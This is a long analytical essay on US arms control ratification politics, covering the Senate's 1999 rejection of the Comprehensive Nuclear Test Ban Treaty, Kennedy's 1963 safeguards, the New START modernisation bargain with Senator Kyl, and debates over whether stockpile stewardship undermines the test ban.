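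In 1997, administration officials had worked out some two dozen conditions with skeptical senators to win approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention from the same Republican-controlled Senate, and Lott voted for that treaty. The 1 October agreement allowed each leader only one amendment, which made a similar negotiation almost impossible.

### Why the treaty lost

Clinton blamed the defeat on partisanship and on the rush to a vote. Lott said the treaty was fundamentally flawed and that politics had nothing to do with it. Kimball, who wanted the treaty to pass, also blames the administration's poor preparation.

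Daschle argued that the Senate was rushing the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee had held one day of hearings on the CTBT, compared with 23 on the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, 19 on START I and 14 on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Helms listed 14 hearings since early 1998 at which the CTBT had come up, but these included sessions on the budget, China and Iraq. His better figure was the seven hearings that three committees held on the treaty alone. He was also right that it got about as much time for floor debate as other recent treaties.

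The lack of committee work mattered more than the hours of floor debate, because most senators depend on a committee to study a treaty for them. Biden could not remember the Senate ever voting on a treaty without a significant committee report. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican known for supporting arms control, said that many senators knew little about the treaty.

Two weeks before the Senate agreed to the schedule, Kyl already had enough votes to defeat the treaty, and by the end of September he had 42 of the 51 senators who eventually voted against it. The rush may have lost the treaty a few of the last nine votes. For the others, it mainly removed any chance to change their minds.

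The administration had that chance for two years and made little use of it. Berger called the treaty one of the president's top priorities in January 1998, but nobody in the White House worked full-time on winning votes for it, and no senior Republican was recruiting other Republicans. After the defeat, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced a task force to work with the Senate on the treaty. Kimball thinks Clinton should have set one up in September 1997.

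Better preparation would at least have uncovered Kyl's campaign, and the Democrats would then have been unlikely to accept Lott's offer. It is much less certain that it would have won 22 Republican votes. Helms could still have refused to hold hearings, and Kimball himself concludes that nobody will ever know whether this Senate could have approved the treaty.

The best evidence of partisanship is the 55–45 vote to return to the treaty. Twenty-four Republicans had asked for a delay, but none voted for one when Lott, their leader, opposed it. Specter also spoke of a lack of trust between Congress and the White House, eight months after the Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial. Lott had angered conservatives by voting for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gave him a reason not to help Clinton again.

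Partisanship explains the refusal to postpone better than it explains the opposition to the treaty. Some Republicans who wanted a delay, including Warner and Lugar, also said they would vote no. The Democrats were at least as united, and none voted against the treaty, although the laboratory directors' doubts were presumably as worrying to Democrats as to Republicans.

Some opponents, including Kyl, would probably have rejected any test ban, whatever safeguards came with it. Kyl opened the debate by attacking arms control in general, and recalled that the Catholic Church had tried to ban the crossbow in 1139.

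On 5 October, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, joined Brent Scowcroft and John Deutch, who had also held senior national security posts, in asking the Senate to put off the decision "without prejudice" to approving the treaty later. When that failed, Kissinger wrote to Helms on the morning of the vote that he could not recommend the treaty "as it now stands". He did not think anyone could verify a ban on very small tests, and he thought the treaty's unlimited duration made this worse. The right to withdraw did not convince him, because he argued that countries are reluctant to leave even a bilateral treaty and would be more reluctant to leave a global one.

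Kissinger's objections were probably sincere, since he had little to gain from embarrassing Clinton after publicly offering him a way out. He objected to the treaty's zero-yield standard and its permanence, neither of which Clinton could change through domestic promises. American negotiators had earlier wanted to allow very small tests and to include an easy way to withdraw after ten years, but other governments had strongly opposed both. A treaty with those terms might have drawn more Republican support, but fewer countries might have joined it.

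The objections and Kyl's lobbying seem to have been enough to defeat the treaty in any vote that autumn. Their effects are hard to separate, because many senators heard the objections from Kyl and his allies before anyone from the administration answered them. Party loyalty and the Democrats' miscalculation explain why the Senate voted at all, even though most senators would have preferred to wait.

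### The contrast with 1963

Clinton's package resembled Kennedy's, but the two presidents faced very different Senates.

| | 1963 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| From the first hearing on the signed treaty to the vote | Six weeks | Eight days |
| Votes needed beyond those the Democrats cast for it | 11 | 23 |
| Republicans who voted for it | 25 | 4 |
| Republican leader | Dirksen, undecided at first, then in favour | Lott, opposed before the debate |
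| President's letter to the Senate's leaders | Gave eight assurances | Asked for a delay |
| Tests still allowed | Underground nuclear explosions | No nuclear explosions |

In 1963, Kennedy got a Senate vote seven weeks after American diplomats signed his treaty, while fear of fallout was still strong. Clinton's treaty did not come to a vote until three years after he signed it. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992, so senators who voted no in 1999 were not voting to resume tests, and several said they supported the moratorium. Rejecting the treaty seemed less politically risky for them than it would have been for a senator in 1963.

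Everett Dirksen, who led a Republican minority that could not control the Senate's schedule, took his constituents' worries to Kennedy and came back with written answers. In 1999 Lott did control the schedule. He had told the Senate on 10 September that he was not prepared to put his "grandson's future at risk in this way", according to the State Department's International Information Programs. Lugar or Warner might have acted as a go-between as Dirksen had, but both had come out against the treaty by the end of the first day of debate, and nobody else took on the role.

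The skeptics had also changed since 1963. The most important ones then were the serving Joint Chiefs, who wanted things a president could give them. In 1999 the Chiefs sided with Clinton, and the most influential opponents were retired officials such as Schlesinger, who had no laboratories or budgets for Clinton to protect. General John Vessey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Warner that the country needed to keep developing new nuclear weapons and might need a few small tests to do so. The treaty banned those tests, so no safeguard consistent with it could allow them.

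Kennedy had offered underground nuclear tests as evidence to worried senators that weapons development would continue. Clinton had only experiments and computers that the directors themselves estimated would not be ready for at least another five years.

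## Judging how much to concede when votes are short

A 2009 Congressional Research Service report described three kinds of package a president might offer with the CTBT. Package A contains measures most senators already accept, such as continuing stockpile stewardship and training more scientists. Package B adds measures that many of the treaty's supporters dislike but would accept to gain votes. Package C would require so much that supporters would rather do without the treaty.

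Suppose 60 senators want the treaty. With invented numbers, the votes might look like this:

| Package | Supporters who stay | Skeptics who join | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| B | 59 | 8 | 67 |
| C | 50 | 14 | 64 |

Conceding more gains votes at first and then loses them. The president has to find out whether any level of concession would yield 67 votes, and for some treaties none will. Asking senators may not settle this, because skeptics have reason to exaggerate how much they need and supporters how soon they would withdraw their support.

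### Seven or eight votes short

When the Congressional Research Service counted in June 2009, the Democrats and their allies held 59 Senate seats, and a 60th was in dispute. Even if all of them had voted for the CTBT, it would have been seven or eight votes short, and its supporters might have wanted a few more for safety. Only four Republicans had voted for the treaty in 1999. Three had since left the Senate, and the fourth, Arlen Specter, had just become a Democrat. The remaining votes therefore had to come from Republicans who had voted no or had never voted on the treaty.

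A senator whose vote is essential has great bargaining power. If exactly eight Republicans are willing to bargain and the president needs all eight, any one of them can hold out for almost anything short of package C. If twelve are willing, the president can do without the four who ask for most, so it is worth negotiating with more senators than ratification requires.

In April 2009 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, gave some idea of how much supporters might have to concede. He said the only ways to ensure the safety of the stockpile were "actual tests" or "a new generation of warheads". The treaty would ban tests. A package could include new warheads, but Obama had just committed himself to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. For supporters who shared that aim, new warheads could easily have been package C. The Congressional Research Service thought a package that supporters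 found comfortable was unlikely to convince opponents.

### Why some presidents pay more

In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue that a president with a reputation as a dove can reach agreements with adversaries, but has to concede more than a hawk would to win support for them. Their argument qualifies the common saying in American politics that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have opened relations with communist China. They built a mathematical model of treaty ratification and compared two pairs of arms control agreements.

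In the model, a country spends a share *d* of its resources on its military, and its rival spends a share *f*. A politician's satisfaction with the result is

(1 − *d*) + *g* × *d* / (*d* + *f*)

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of the two sides' combined military effort, multiplied by *g*, the weight the politician gives it. Hawks have a high *g* and doves a low one.

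In a hypothetical case, the country spends 15 percent of its resources on its military and its rival spends 10 percent. A treaty would cut both figures by five percentage points.

| Outcome | Dove (*g* = 0.4) | Hawk (*g* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| Treaty, and the rival complies | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Treaty, but the rival cheats | 1.10 | 1.35 |

A dovish president is slightly better off with the treaty even if the rival cheats, because the dove wanted to spend less anyway. A hawkish president gains only if the rival complies. Senators can therefore take a hawk's signature as evidence that the treaty is safe, while a dove's signature is much weaker evidence.

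Most senators cannot judge the rival for themselves, so they look to a colleague who specialises in defence, whom Kreps and colleagues call the endorser. Specialists are often more hawkish than the pivotal senator and prefer smaller cuts. A dovish president can offer a more modest treaty, risk defeat, or win the endorser over with a side payment, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

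In the model, a senator's endorsement carries information even when everyone knows the president won it with concessions. The endorser knows whether the treaty is safe and would demand more to support an unsafe one, so other senators can learn something from the size of the concessions, provided they can see them.

That inference is harder in the real Senate, because an endorser may also demand more concessions to deny the other party a success. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that this motive is hard to distinguish from a real worry about security. As the parties move further apart, ratifying even a safe treaty takes larger concessions.

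The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. The SALT agreements limited American and Soviet missiles and other long-range nuclear weapons. The Moscow Treaty and New START limited the warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy.

| Agreement | President | Main side payment | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon | New submarines and a bomber | Each approved 88–2 |
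| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Defence budget increase of around 4 percent | No vote; Carter withdrew it |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | Approved 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion plan for warheads and laboratories | Approved 71–26 |

Carter came closer than the table suggests. He needed the support of Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. Carter resisted for months, partly because agreeing could lose him votes on the left. Three senators had already written to him that building up weapons the treaty did not cover would violate its spirit.

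On 12 December 1979 Carter announced a spending increase of around 4 percent. Nunn was still not satisfied, but seemed to be leaning towards the treaty. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, no plausible increase could have persuaded the Senate that the treaty was safe.

These are only four cases, and they differed in more than the presidents' reputations. SALT II was broader than SALT I. New START followed Russia's invasion of Georgia. It also needed a new inspection system, whereas the Moscow Treaty relied on an existing one. Whether Carter would have won a vote on SALT II before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan is a matter of judgment.

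The test ban votes weakly support the same conclusion. Kennedy and Clinton, both Democrats, needed elaborate packages of safeguards. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, needed only a mild declaration, but his treaties also restricted the weapons programme much less than Clinton's did.

### Paying people inside the government

A president has to make concessions to executive branch officials as well as senators. *Politics over Promise* (Miller, 1984) describes how the bargaining starts among these officials, before there is a treaty to ratify. Carter recalled that SALT II took as much negotiation in the United States as with the Soviet Union. Officials whose programmes would suffer want something in return, and those who lose the internal argument can take it to the Senate.

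Sometimes the president makes concessions in the terms of the treaty itself. Nixon did not seriously pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, and Miller attributes this partly to strong opposition from the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and the Joint Chiefs. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought that winning their support would require too many concessions. A count of the promises made at ratification does not include concessions of this kind.

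Miller also counts the new weapons that Laird and the Chiefs demanded in 1972 in return for supporting SALT I. Kreps and colleagues agree that they made this demand but think Nixon gave up little by meeting it. Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway.

This suggests that a president can bargain without giving up much by offering something the president already wants but the skeptic doubts will happen. The offer works less well if the skeptic expects to get the same thing without voting for the treaty, as many senators could expect in 1999.

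Timing also affects how much a president has to concede. Miller estimated that as many as two years in every four are bad for arms control, because presidents are either campaigning or reviewing their predecessor's policies. He also found public support unreliable, because many Americans favoured arms control in general but also wanted military superiority and were lukewarm about particular treaties.

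### An offer nobody took up

Retired general Shalikashvili consulted senators about their objections during a ten-month review, then reported to Clinton on 5 January 2001 in *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Some critics wanted to renegotiate the treaty so that it would expire after a fixed period or allow small tests. Shalikashvili thought other governments would refuse, as they had during the original negotiations. If Washington reopened the text, other countries would also ask for changes, such as a ban on computer simulations and subcritical experiments. The United States could then lose the programme that had replaced its tests.

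Shalikashvili therefore looked for changes the United States could make by itself. The joint review he proposed for every ten years would give senators much of what an expiry date would, without another government's consent. He also recommended:

- more money for monitoring foreign tests;
- a budget for stockpile stewardship that covered several years at a time;
- priority for inspecting and refurbishing warheads over large scientific projects;
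- strict limits on changes to warhead designs;
- a permanent panel of independent scientists to advise the programme.

These were sensible answers to complaints that senators had actually made.

Shalikashvili urged the government to carry out most of his recommendations early, whatever happened to the treaty. This was reasonable security advice, but it left the government less to trade for votes. Clinton left office 15 days after receiving the report, and George W. Bush did not ask the Senate to reconsider the CTBT. The failure to ratify is therefore weak evidence of whether the package was large enough, since no president offered it to doubtful senators in return for their votes.

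### New START and the price of Senator Kyl

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Obama signed it in April 2010 and sent it to the Senate in May with a ten-year plan for the nuclear arsenal. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the plan provided $80 billion for the NNSA's weapons work and outlined another $100 billion in spending. The $80 billion was about $10 billion more than previously planned.

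Not all of the increase was a concession to skeptics. The Obama administration's *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) estimated that the weapons budget had lost about 20 percent of its purchasing power since fiscal 2005. Obama agreed that the complex needed modernising, but presented the plan as more than he would have preferred.

The administration wanted the endorsement of Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the CTBT. His Republican colleagues had more or less authorised him to negotiate for them, and administration officials had at least 30 exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010. In November the Republicans gained six Senate seats. *Senate Approves New START* reports that a Senate staff member told the Arms Control Association, its publisher, that "the price for New START just went up". That month Obama added $4.1 billion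 to the plan, bringing the total for weapons work to about $85 billion.

On 16 November Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty that year. Obama sought a vote anyway, although he needed at least nine Republican votes if every senator took part. He kept the spending plan in place and found another endorser, Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also to the right of the pivotal senator. The secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and several Republican former secretaries of state also supported the treaty.

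The Senate approved New START on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. It had accepted two amendments by Kyl to the resolution of ratification, one to speed up funding for the weapons complex and the other to ensure that the country replaced its ageing missiles, submarines and bombers. Kyl still voted no, as did John McCain, whose amendment on missile defence the Senate had also accepted.

With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes and got 71. The modernisation plan decided the outcome only if at least seven of the 13 Republicans who voted yes would have voted no without it. A few of them, such as Richard Lugar, had supported the treaty before the debate began. Corker cited "all the things we have done" as a result of the treaty, and the plan probably persuaded some of the others. The backing of the military and of respected Republicans must also have helped.

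Obama got something for the money even though Kyl voted against the treaty, because Kyl had negotiated terms that other Republicans could accept without his vote. But Kyl got the money without committing to vote for the treaty. A president who negotiates with one senator on behalf of a group should find out early which members will vote yes, and should make the final concessions only in return for their public support.

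### Whether the money followed

The Senate wrote the bargain into its resolution more precisely than it had in the CTBT amendment of 1999. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), refers to a specific ten-year budget. If Congress provided less than that budget required, the president had 60 days to report how he would make up the shortfall, how it would affect the weapons, and "whether and why" the country should stay in the treaty.

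The president also had to certify that he intended to speed up the design of two buildings, one for plutonium work at Los Alamos and one for uranium work in Tennessee, and to request full funding once the designs were complete.

But the promise to provide the money was only a "sense of the Senate", a statement of opinion with no legal force, while the duty to report was binding.

For fiscal 2012, the first full budget after the vote, Obama requested the planned $7.6 billion, but Congress provided $416 million less, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties*. This triggered the report on the shortfall. For fiscal 2013 Obama requested $372 million less than planned, though this was $363 million more than Congress had provided the year before. A 2011 law limiting federal spending had made the original plan harder to afford.

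In the same budget, Obama asked for $340 million for the uranium building, $180 million more than in 2012, but put off the plutonium building for at least five years. He had certified in February 2011 that he would speed up the designs "to the extent possible", as the Arms Control Association's *Reality Check* pointed out. That phrase probably allowed him to say he had kept his word, though senators who thought they had secured both buildings could reasonably disagree.

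The Heritage Foundation complained in *Bait and Switch on Nuclear Modernization Must Stop* that the promises had "not survived the first year" of the treaty. Corker suggested that he might oppose future treaties. That is a serious problem for a president who expects to need the same senators again, and Obama's advisers still hoped to bring the CTBT to a vote.

Supporters of the administration could answer that funding had fallen only about 5 percent short, that the House had made the 2012 cut, and that officials had warned in November 2010 that their projections were not "fixed in stone". These points were fair, but they also show how little a president can guarantee. A president can normally serve only eight years, so one president cannot keep even a promise to request money for ten.

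Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee tried to enforce the bargain by blocking money to carry out New START, in response to a shortfall that the House had helped to cause.

Kyl later blamed both Obama and the House appropriators. He said that by early 2021 the modernisation programme had no chance of finishing in the 10 to 15 years he and others had envisioned, according to Exchange Monitor. He was somewhat happier with Congress under President Trump, when it sharply increased the weapons budget. By 2026 the NNSA was requesting $27.4 billion a year for weapons work, more than three times the 2012 figure without adjusting for inflation. The money came late, and for reasons that went well beyond the 2010 bargain.

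The money also did not always buy what the planners had expected. Billingslea (2025) told senators that cost overruns and delays threatened the replacement of ageing systems in two of the three parts of the nuclear force, which consists of missiles, submarines and bombers.

New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but Trump said in January, "If it expires, it expires," as the Quincy Institute noted. The weapons programme continues without the treaty that helped to justify it. Because a building or a submarine can outlast a treaty by decades, supporters deciding how much to concede should compare how long each side of the bargain will last.

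### France and Russia

Other governments had to satisfy their own weapons establishments before accepting the CTBT. Russia and France had wanted the treaty to allow small explosions. It did not, but both had ratified it by the time Shalikashvili reported.

France took much of its compensation in advance. Despite protests around the world, it carried out six tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, then relied on a simulation programme that includes a very large laser. French scientists had the test data before the treaty existed, so no later parliament could take it away by cutting a budget, whereas the American laboratories had only a promise of money. But if one country tests first, others may do the same, and a rush of tests before a ban can endanger the negotiations.

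Ratification may not last. Russia ratified in 2000, waited 23 years for the United States to do the same, and then revoked its ratification.

Russia's withdrawal of its ratification probably means that a president would have to concede more to get the CTBT through the Senate. In 2009 Obama could point out that Russia had already ratified, but a president who tried again today could not. Skeptics could also cite American accusations that Russia and China have conducted secret tests. In the model that Kreps and colleagues use, such doubts lead an endorser to demand more concessions, and SALT II shows that these demands can exceed what a president is able to grant.

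## Counting what the concessions did to the treaties' own aims

A president can win ratification with concessions that defeat the purpose of the treaty. The public wanted the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to reduce fallout, and President Kennedy wanted it to slow the arms race and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the preamble, the parties also said they were seeking an end to all nuclear tests "for all time". The first safeguard, a vigorous programme of underground tests, was compatible with reducing fallout but worked against the other aims.

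### American tests before and after the treaty

The United States tested more often after the treaty than before it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 268 American tests from 1953 through 1962 and 389 from 1964 through 1973, an increase of 45 percent.

| Years | US tests | Busiest year | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–62 | 268 | 1962 (96 tests) | Mostly above ground |
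| 1964–73 | 389 | 1968 (56 tests) | All underground |
| 1974–83 | 184 | 1974 and 1975 (22 tests each) | All underground |

These figures leave out joint tests with Britain, and 1963 itself, because the treaty took effect during that year.

After 1962 the United States tested only underground. Of the 300 tests it had carried out by the end of that year, 206 were in the atmosphere and five under water.

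The increase is partly due to the moratorium, which lowered the earlier decade's total. The United States held no tests in 1959 or 1960 and only ten in 1961. In the eight years when it did test, it averaged about 34 tests a year, compared with 39 in the decade after the treaty. No later year came close to the 96 tests of 1962. The totals also don't measure size, since a 92-ton excavation experiment and an 870-kiloton weapon test from the same decade each count as one test.

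Nobody can tell from these numbers what would have happened without a treaty. The United States would have held 960 tests in ten years at its 1962 pace, but none if both sides had returned to a moratorium. The 1962 series was partly a response to the Soviet tests of 1961 and might not have continued even without a treaty. The treaty did not stop the United States from testing new weapons, but the record does not establish that the treaty or its safeguards caused the increase.

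### What the underground tests achieved

By 1971 the Pentagon's Carl Walske was crediting underground tests with better weapons as well as knowledge of how vulnerable missiles were. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he said that without the tests since 1963, the United States would have had systems that might be only "a fraction as effective" against defended targets as the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. He also said that an effective missile defence would most likely have been impossible without the tests.

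The Navy's submarine-launched Poseidon and the Air Force's silo-based Minuteman III missiles each carried several warheads that could strike different targets, so the United States could add thousands of warheads without building more missiles. This required small, powerful warheads, which designers developed through underground tests.

Opponents of testing agreed with Walske about its effects. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Calls for Total Test Ban Without On-Site Inspection* (1972) argued that a complete ban five years earlier would have slowed or even prevented the deployment of multiple warheads and missile defences. The federation thought both made nuclear war more likely. Walske was defending the test programme and the federation wanted to end it, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the permitted tests advanced the arms race that Kennedy had hoped to slow.

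Some of the gains were of doubtful value even to the military. In 1971 the United States tested a warhead for its Spartan missile interceptor in a very large underground explosion in Alaska, called Cannikin. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos had told senators that high-yield Spartans would be useful only "in a limited way", according to the Congressional Record. In 1972 the ABM Treaty limited each side to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors each.

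Multiple warheads were harder to give up. A witness told a Senate committee in 1971 that if the superpowers limited missile defences, the United States would have no need for Poseidon, a multiple-warhead missile designed to get past them. But the witness feared that the rush to deploy multiple warheads might already have made them "non-negotiable" (Congressional Record). The ABM Treaty later limited the defences, but the military already had Poseidon by then and kept it in service.

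### Stone's case against the bargain

I. F. Stone, a left-wing American journalist, argued in The New York Review of Books in May 1970 that the arms race had "merely moved underground". He blamed the way the Kennedy administration had won over the military and the Senate. Kennedy told the public that the treaty could help slow the arms race, but his officials presented it to senators as a way to stay ahead in it.

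Stone took most of his evidence from the 1963 hearings. Defense Secretary McNamara testified that confining the Soviets to underground tests, where the United States had more experience, would "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". He also described plans to increase the American missile force from about 500 to more than 1,700 by 1966. General LeMay of the Air Force expected the treaty to raise the military budget. Senator George McGovern, who supported the treaty, complained that after so many assurances a casual observer might think the Senate was approving it "so that we can accelerate the arms race".

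Stone compared the safeguards to a treaty between the military and the civilian government, and thought they had proved more significant than the test ban. He wrote that the peace movement had treated them as a token concession to the military and had hardly read them.

Some of this evidence is weak. The Atomic Energy Commission told Stone that there had been 98 American tests before the treaty and 210 since, so he reported that the number had more than doubled. The official list now shows 300 tests by the end of 1962. That list includes 100 atmospheric tests in Nevada, so the commission's press officer may have given him only part of the total. Stone correctly suspected that the commission was hiding tests, but the correct figures weaken his comparison.

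The missile build-up is also poor evidence against the treaty because, as Stone acknowledged, the administration had set the target in 1961. McNamara told the senators that a properly inspected ban on all tests would do even more to preserve the American lead, so he would apparently have accepted a stricter treaty.

Stone was more persuasive about public opinion. Fallout had frightened people because it put radioactive strontium in their children's milk. When the tests moved underground, that fear faded and the campaign against testing lost most of its force. In a 1971 staff report, the Senate's arms control subcommittee similarly concluded that nuclear testing had "virtually disappeared as a public issue" after the treaty, while the rate of testing rose. The subcommittee's chairman, Edmund Muskie (1973), later put the report in the Congressional Record.

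### What the treaty's defenders could answer

The treaty's clearest success was in reducing fallout. The U.S. Department of Energy notes that monitors detected radioactivity beyond the test site after nearly every Nevada test before September 1961. Underground tests leaked much less often. Of the 115 tests on the official list from 14 May 1964 to 3 December 1966, 13, or about one in nine, released radioactivity that was detected beyond the site. In two of those cases, only aircraft detected it.

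These counts of tests probably understate how much people's exposure to radiation fell, because an explosion in the open air releases all its radioactive products, whereas most leaks from underground tests release only a small part of them. Some of the improvement came before the treaty, because the United States had moved most of its Nevada tests underground in 1961. But it tested repeatedly in the atmosphere over the Pacific in 1962, and the treaty ended that. France and China, which had not signed, continued to test in the atmosphere.

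Defenders could also say that a wider ban was unavailable. Kennedy sought one first, but according to Muskie's staff report, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections and the Soviet Union would accept only three. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later said that no technical reason had prevented agreement, only "political considerations on both sides." That makes the failure look more regrettable, but it doesn't show that Kennedy could have avoided it, because he would still have had to win over the Joint Chiefs and the Senate.

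The limited treaty might also have failed without the safeguards, since they helped win the Chiefs' support. In that case, the laboratories could have kept testing underground and in the atmosphere, and they would probably have developed multiple warheads anyway. The bargain looks good compared with having no treaty at all, which was a more likely alternative in September 1963 than the complete ban Stone used for comparison.

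The 1963 bargain looks worse over the following decade, when a complete ban became more practical. By 1972 the Federation of American Scientists believed that much of the opposition to a complete ban came from a desire to develop new weapons, retest old ones and keep the laboratories "vigorous", rather than from fear of Soviet cheating. The 1963 safeguards had promised both the tests and the laboratories, so people whose work depended on those promises had good reason to oppose a treaty that would end that work.

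They could also find new reasons to continue. Once the laboratories had developed the new missile warheads, Walske began to stress the need to check that old ones still worked. The Pentagon could cite only five principal cases since the mid-1950s in which a test had been essential to correcting a stockpiled weapon. The federation predicted that reliability might become a major argument against a ban, as it did in 1999.

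The monitoring safeguard had the opposite effect. Muskie said that a decade of American research on detecting explosions had "paid off handsomely", and that seismologists could now reliably distinguish earthquakes from underground explosions of a few kilotons. Better detection weakened the demand for on-site inspections, which had blocked a complete ban in 1963. In June 1973 the Foreign Relations Committee voted 14 to 1 for a resolution urging the United States to suspend underground tests as long as the Soviet Union did, according to the Congressional Record. The next year, however, President Nixon signed only the first of the Threshold treaties.

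### Does the comprehensive ban favour rich nuclear states?

The CTBT ruled out underground tests, so critics focused on the research it allowed. According to its preamble, ending nuclear explosions will constrain "the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". Critics object that a country with a thousand past tests, powerful lasers and the best computers can keep improving its weapons under such a ban, while a country without them cannot.

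Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues (1995), in *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime*, made this case for Greenpeace and the Western States Legal Foundation, a disarmament group, before negotiators had finished the treaty. They based it on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and eliminating nuclear weapons. In return, countries without nuclear weapons had promised never to acquire them. The American laboratories had instructions to keep the ability to "design, fabricate, and certify new nuclear warheads" without testing. Veiluva and colleagues took this to mean that the United States was already planning to get round a ban it had not yet agreed to.

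They also questioned why the warheads had to be so reliable. They argued that a country that only wants to retaliate needs just a reasonable chance that its weapons will explode, and that a country needs to know their exact yield mainly if it plans to strike first and destroy an enemy's missiles in their silos. This argument goes too far, because a military may want predictable weapons for retaliation too, but it is fair to ask how much certainty stockpile stewardship has to provide.

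India raised the problem of inequality during the negotiations. On 20 June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that India "cannot accept any restraints on its capability" unless other countries accepted an obligation to eliminate their nuclear weapons. India's refusal was a serious loss, partly because the CTBT cannot take effect without India. According to the former American arms control official Pierce Corden, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had been the first to propose a halt to testing, in 1954, with the aim of capping advances in weapons technology. In 1972 the Federation of American Scientists had thought India would find it hard to stay out of a complete ban.

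The permitted laboratory research may have made the treaty look more unequal, but India would probably have refused it even if the programmes had been smaller. Ghose's condition was an obligation to disarm, which none of the nuclear powers was ready to accept. India also tested weapons two years later, so it had reasons to avoid a ban that were unrelated to American laser research.

Thirty years later, Stewart Prager, a retired Princeton physicist, and Denisse Córdova Carrizales, a doctoral student at MIT, made a broader case against the programme in the Physics Today article *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (2026). They call stewardship "a test-ban work-around" and argue that it violates the spirit of the CTBT.

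They argue that the test ban is meant to limit what countries learn about nuclear explosions, but that the United States now learns more from stewardship than it did from tests. Britain, China, France and Russia have similar programmes, and countries without one may try to catch up. China is building a laser fusion facility whose experimental bay is about 50 percent larger than the one at Livermore. They also argue that rivals may fear the research will lead to new weapons and respond with their own. The United States restricts exports of supercomputers because of their military value, so other countries cannot simply buy the same substitute for testing.

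They also show how the purpose of stewardship has changed. According to the programme's 1994 strategy, "No new weapons are being designed." In 2018 the Pentagon rejected a rigid policy of "no new nuclear capabilities", and in its 2025 plan the programme aims to define warheads for "anticipated future threats". This supports their warning that research meant to maintain old weapons can later help develop new ones.

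Their claim that scientists learn more from stewardship than from testing is less convincing. They support it with a former Livermore official's remark that scientists now know much more about chemical explosives, which is weak evidence about whether a new warhead would work. They also warn that new designs could create pressure to resume testing. If so, stewardship is not a full substitute for tests, and the treaty still restrains designers more than they suggest.

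### The case that stewardship keeps the ban alive

The treaty's supporters argue that a ban on explosions achieves most of its purpose even if research continues. John Holum, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a Senate subcommittee in the late 1990s that the treaty would curb the development of more advanced weapons and so essentially rule out another arms race like the Cold War's. The record so far partly supports this, since the first new American warhead design since the 1980s is still only planned.

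Stewardship contributes by letting officials say that they do not need tests, as several did after President Trump's order of October 2025. If the laboratories had spent thirty years without the means to examine the warheads, some of those officials might have asked for a test. Other countries would then probably have tested too.

Prager and Córdova Carrizales answer that no adversary would bet its survival on American warheads failing, so such precise assurance is unnecessary. They would prefer a United States with neither tests nor stewardship, and think a smaller programme could keep the weapons safe with only a small loss of reliability. They may be right about adversaries, but the safeguards were meant to reassure American generals, laboratory directors and senators, who are much harder to satisfy. Even a large stewardship programme did not win over enough senators in 1999.

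A smaller programme might be enough to sustain the moratorium, since a president doesn't need 67 Senate votes to refrain from testing. But nobody has tried it, and a country that cut too far might not find out until its experts had left. Restricting what the laboratories do with their knowledge seems safer, for example through the strict limits on design changes that General Shalikashvili recommended.

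### A test for concessions

Before granting a concession, a negotiator should ask whether it preserves an existing capability, advances the capability the treaty is meant to restrain, or creates a group opposed to a wider ban. A concession can do more than one of these.

| Concession | Does it preserve existing capability? | Does it advance the restrained capability? | Does it build a constituency against a wider ban? |
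|---|---|---|---|
| Underground tests, 1963 | Yes | Yes, including warheads for new missiles | Yes, among the laboratories and the military |
| Stockpile stewardship | Yes | Somewhat, and more if it supports new designs | Yes, against limits on weapons research, though it weakens the case for testing |
| Readiness to test | Yes | Not unless the country tests | A little, among those who maintain it |
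| Detection research | Not its purpose | No | No; it makes a wider ban easier to verify |
| The pledge to withdraw if warheads fail | It allows tests to restore confidence | Not unless the country withdraws | Probably not |

Concessions that preserve a capability usually do the least harm, because the treaty's supporters already live with what exists. Concessions that advance a capability do more, and how much more depends on the treaty's purpose. If the 1963 treaty had aimed only to reduce fallout, allowing underground tests would have done almost nothing to undermine it. But the treaty was also supposed to slow the arms race, and allowing the tests seriously weakened it for that purpose, though the concession was perhaps still justified when the alternative was no treaty.

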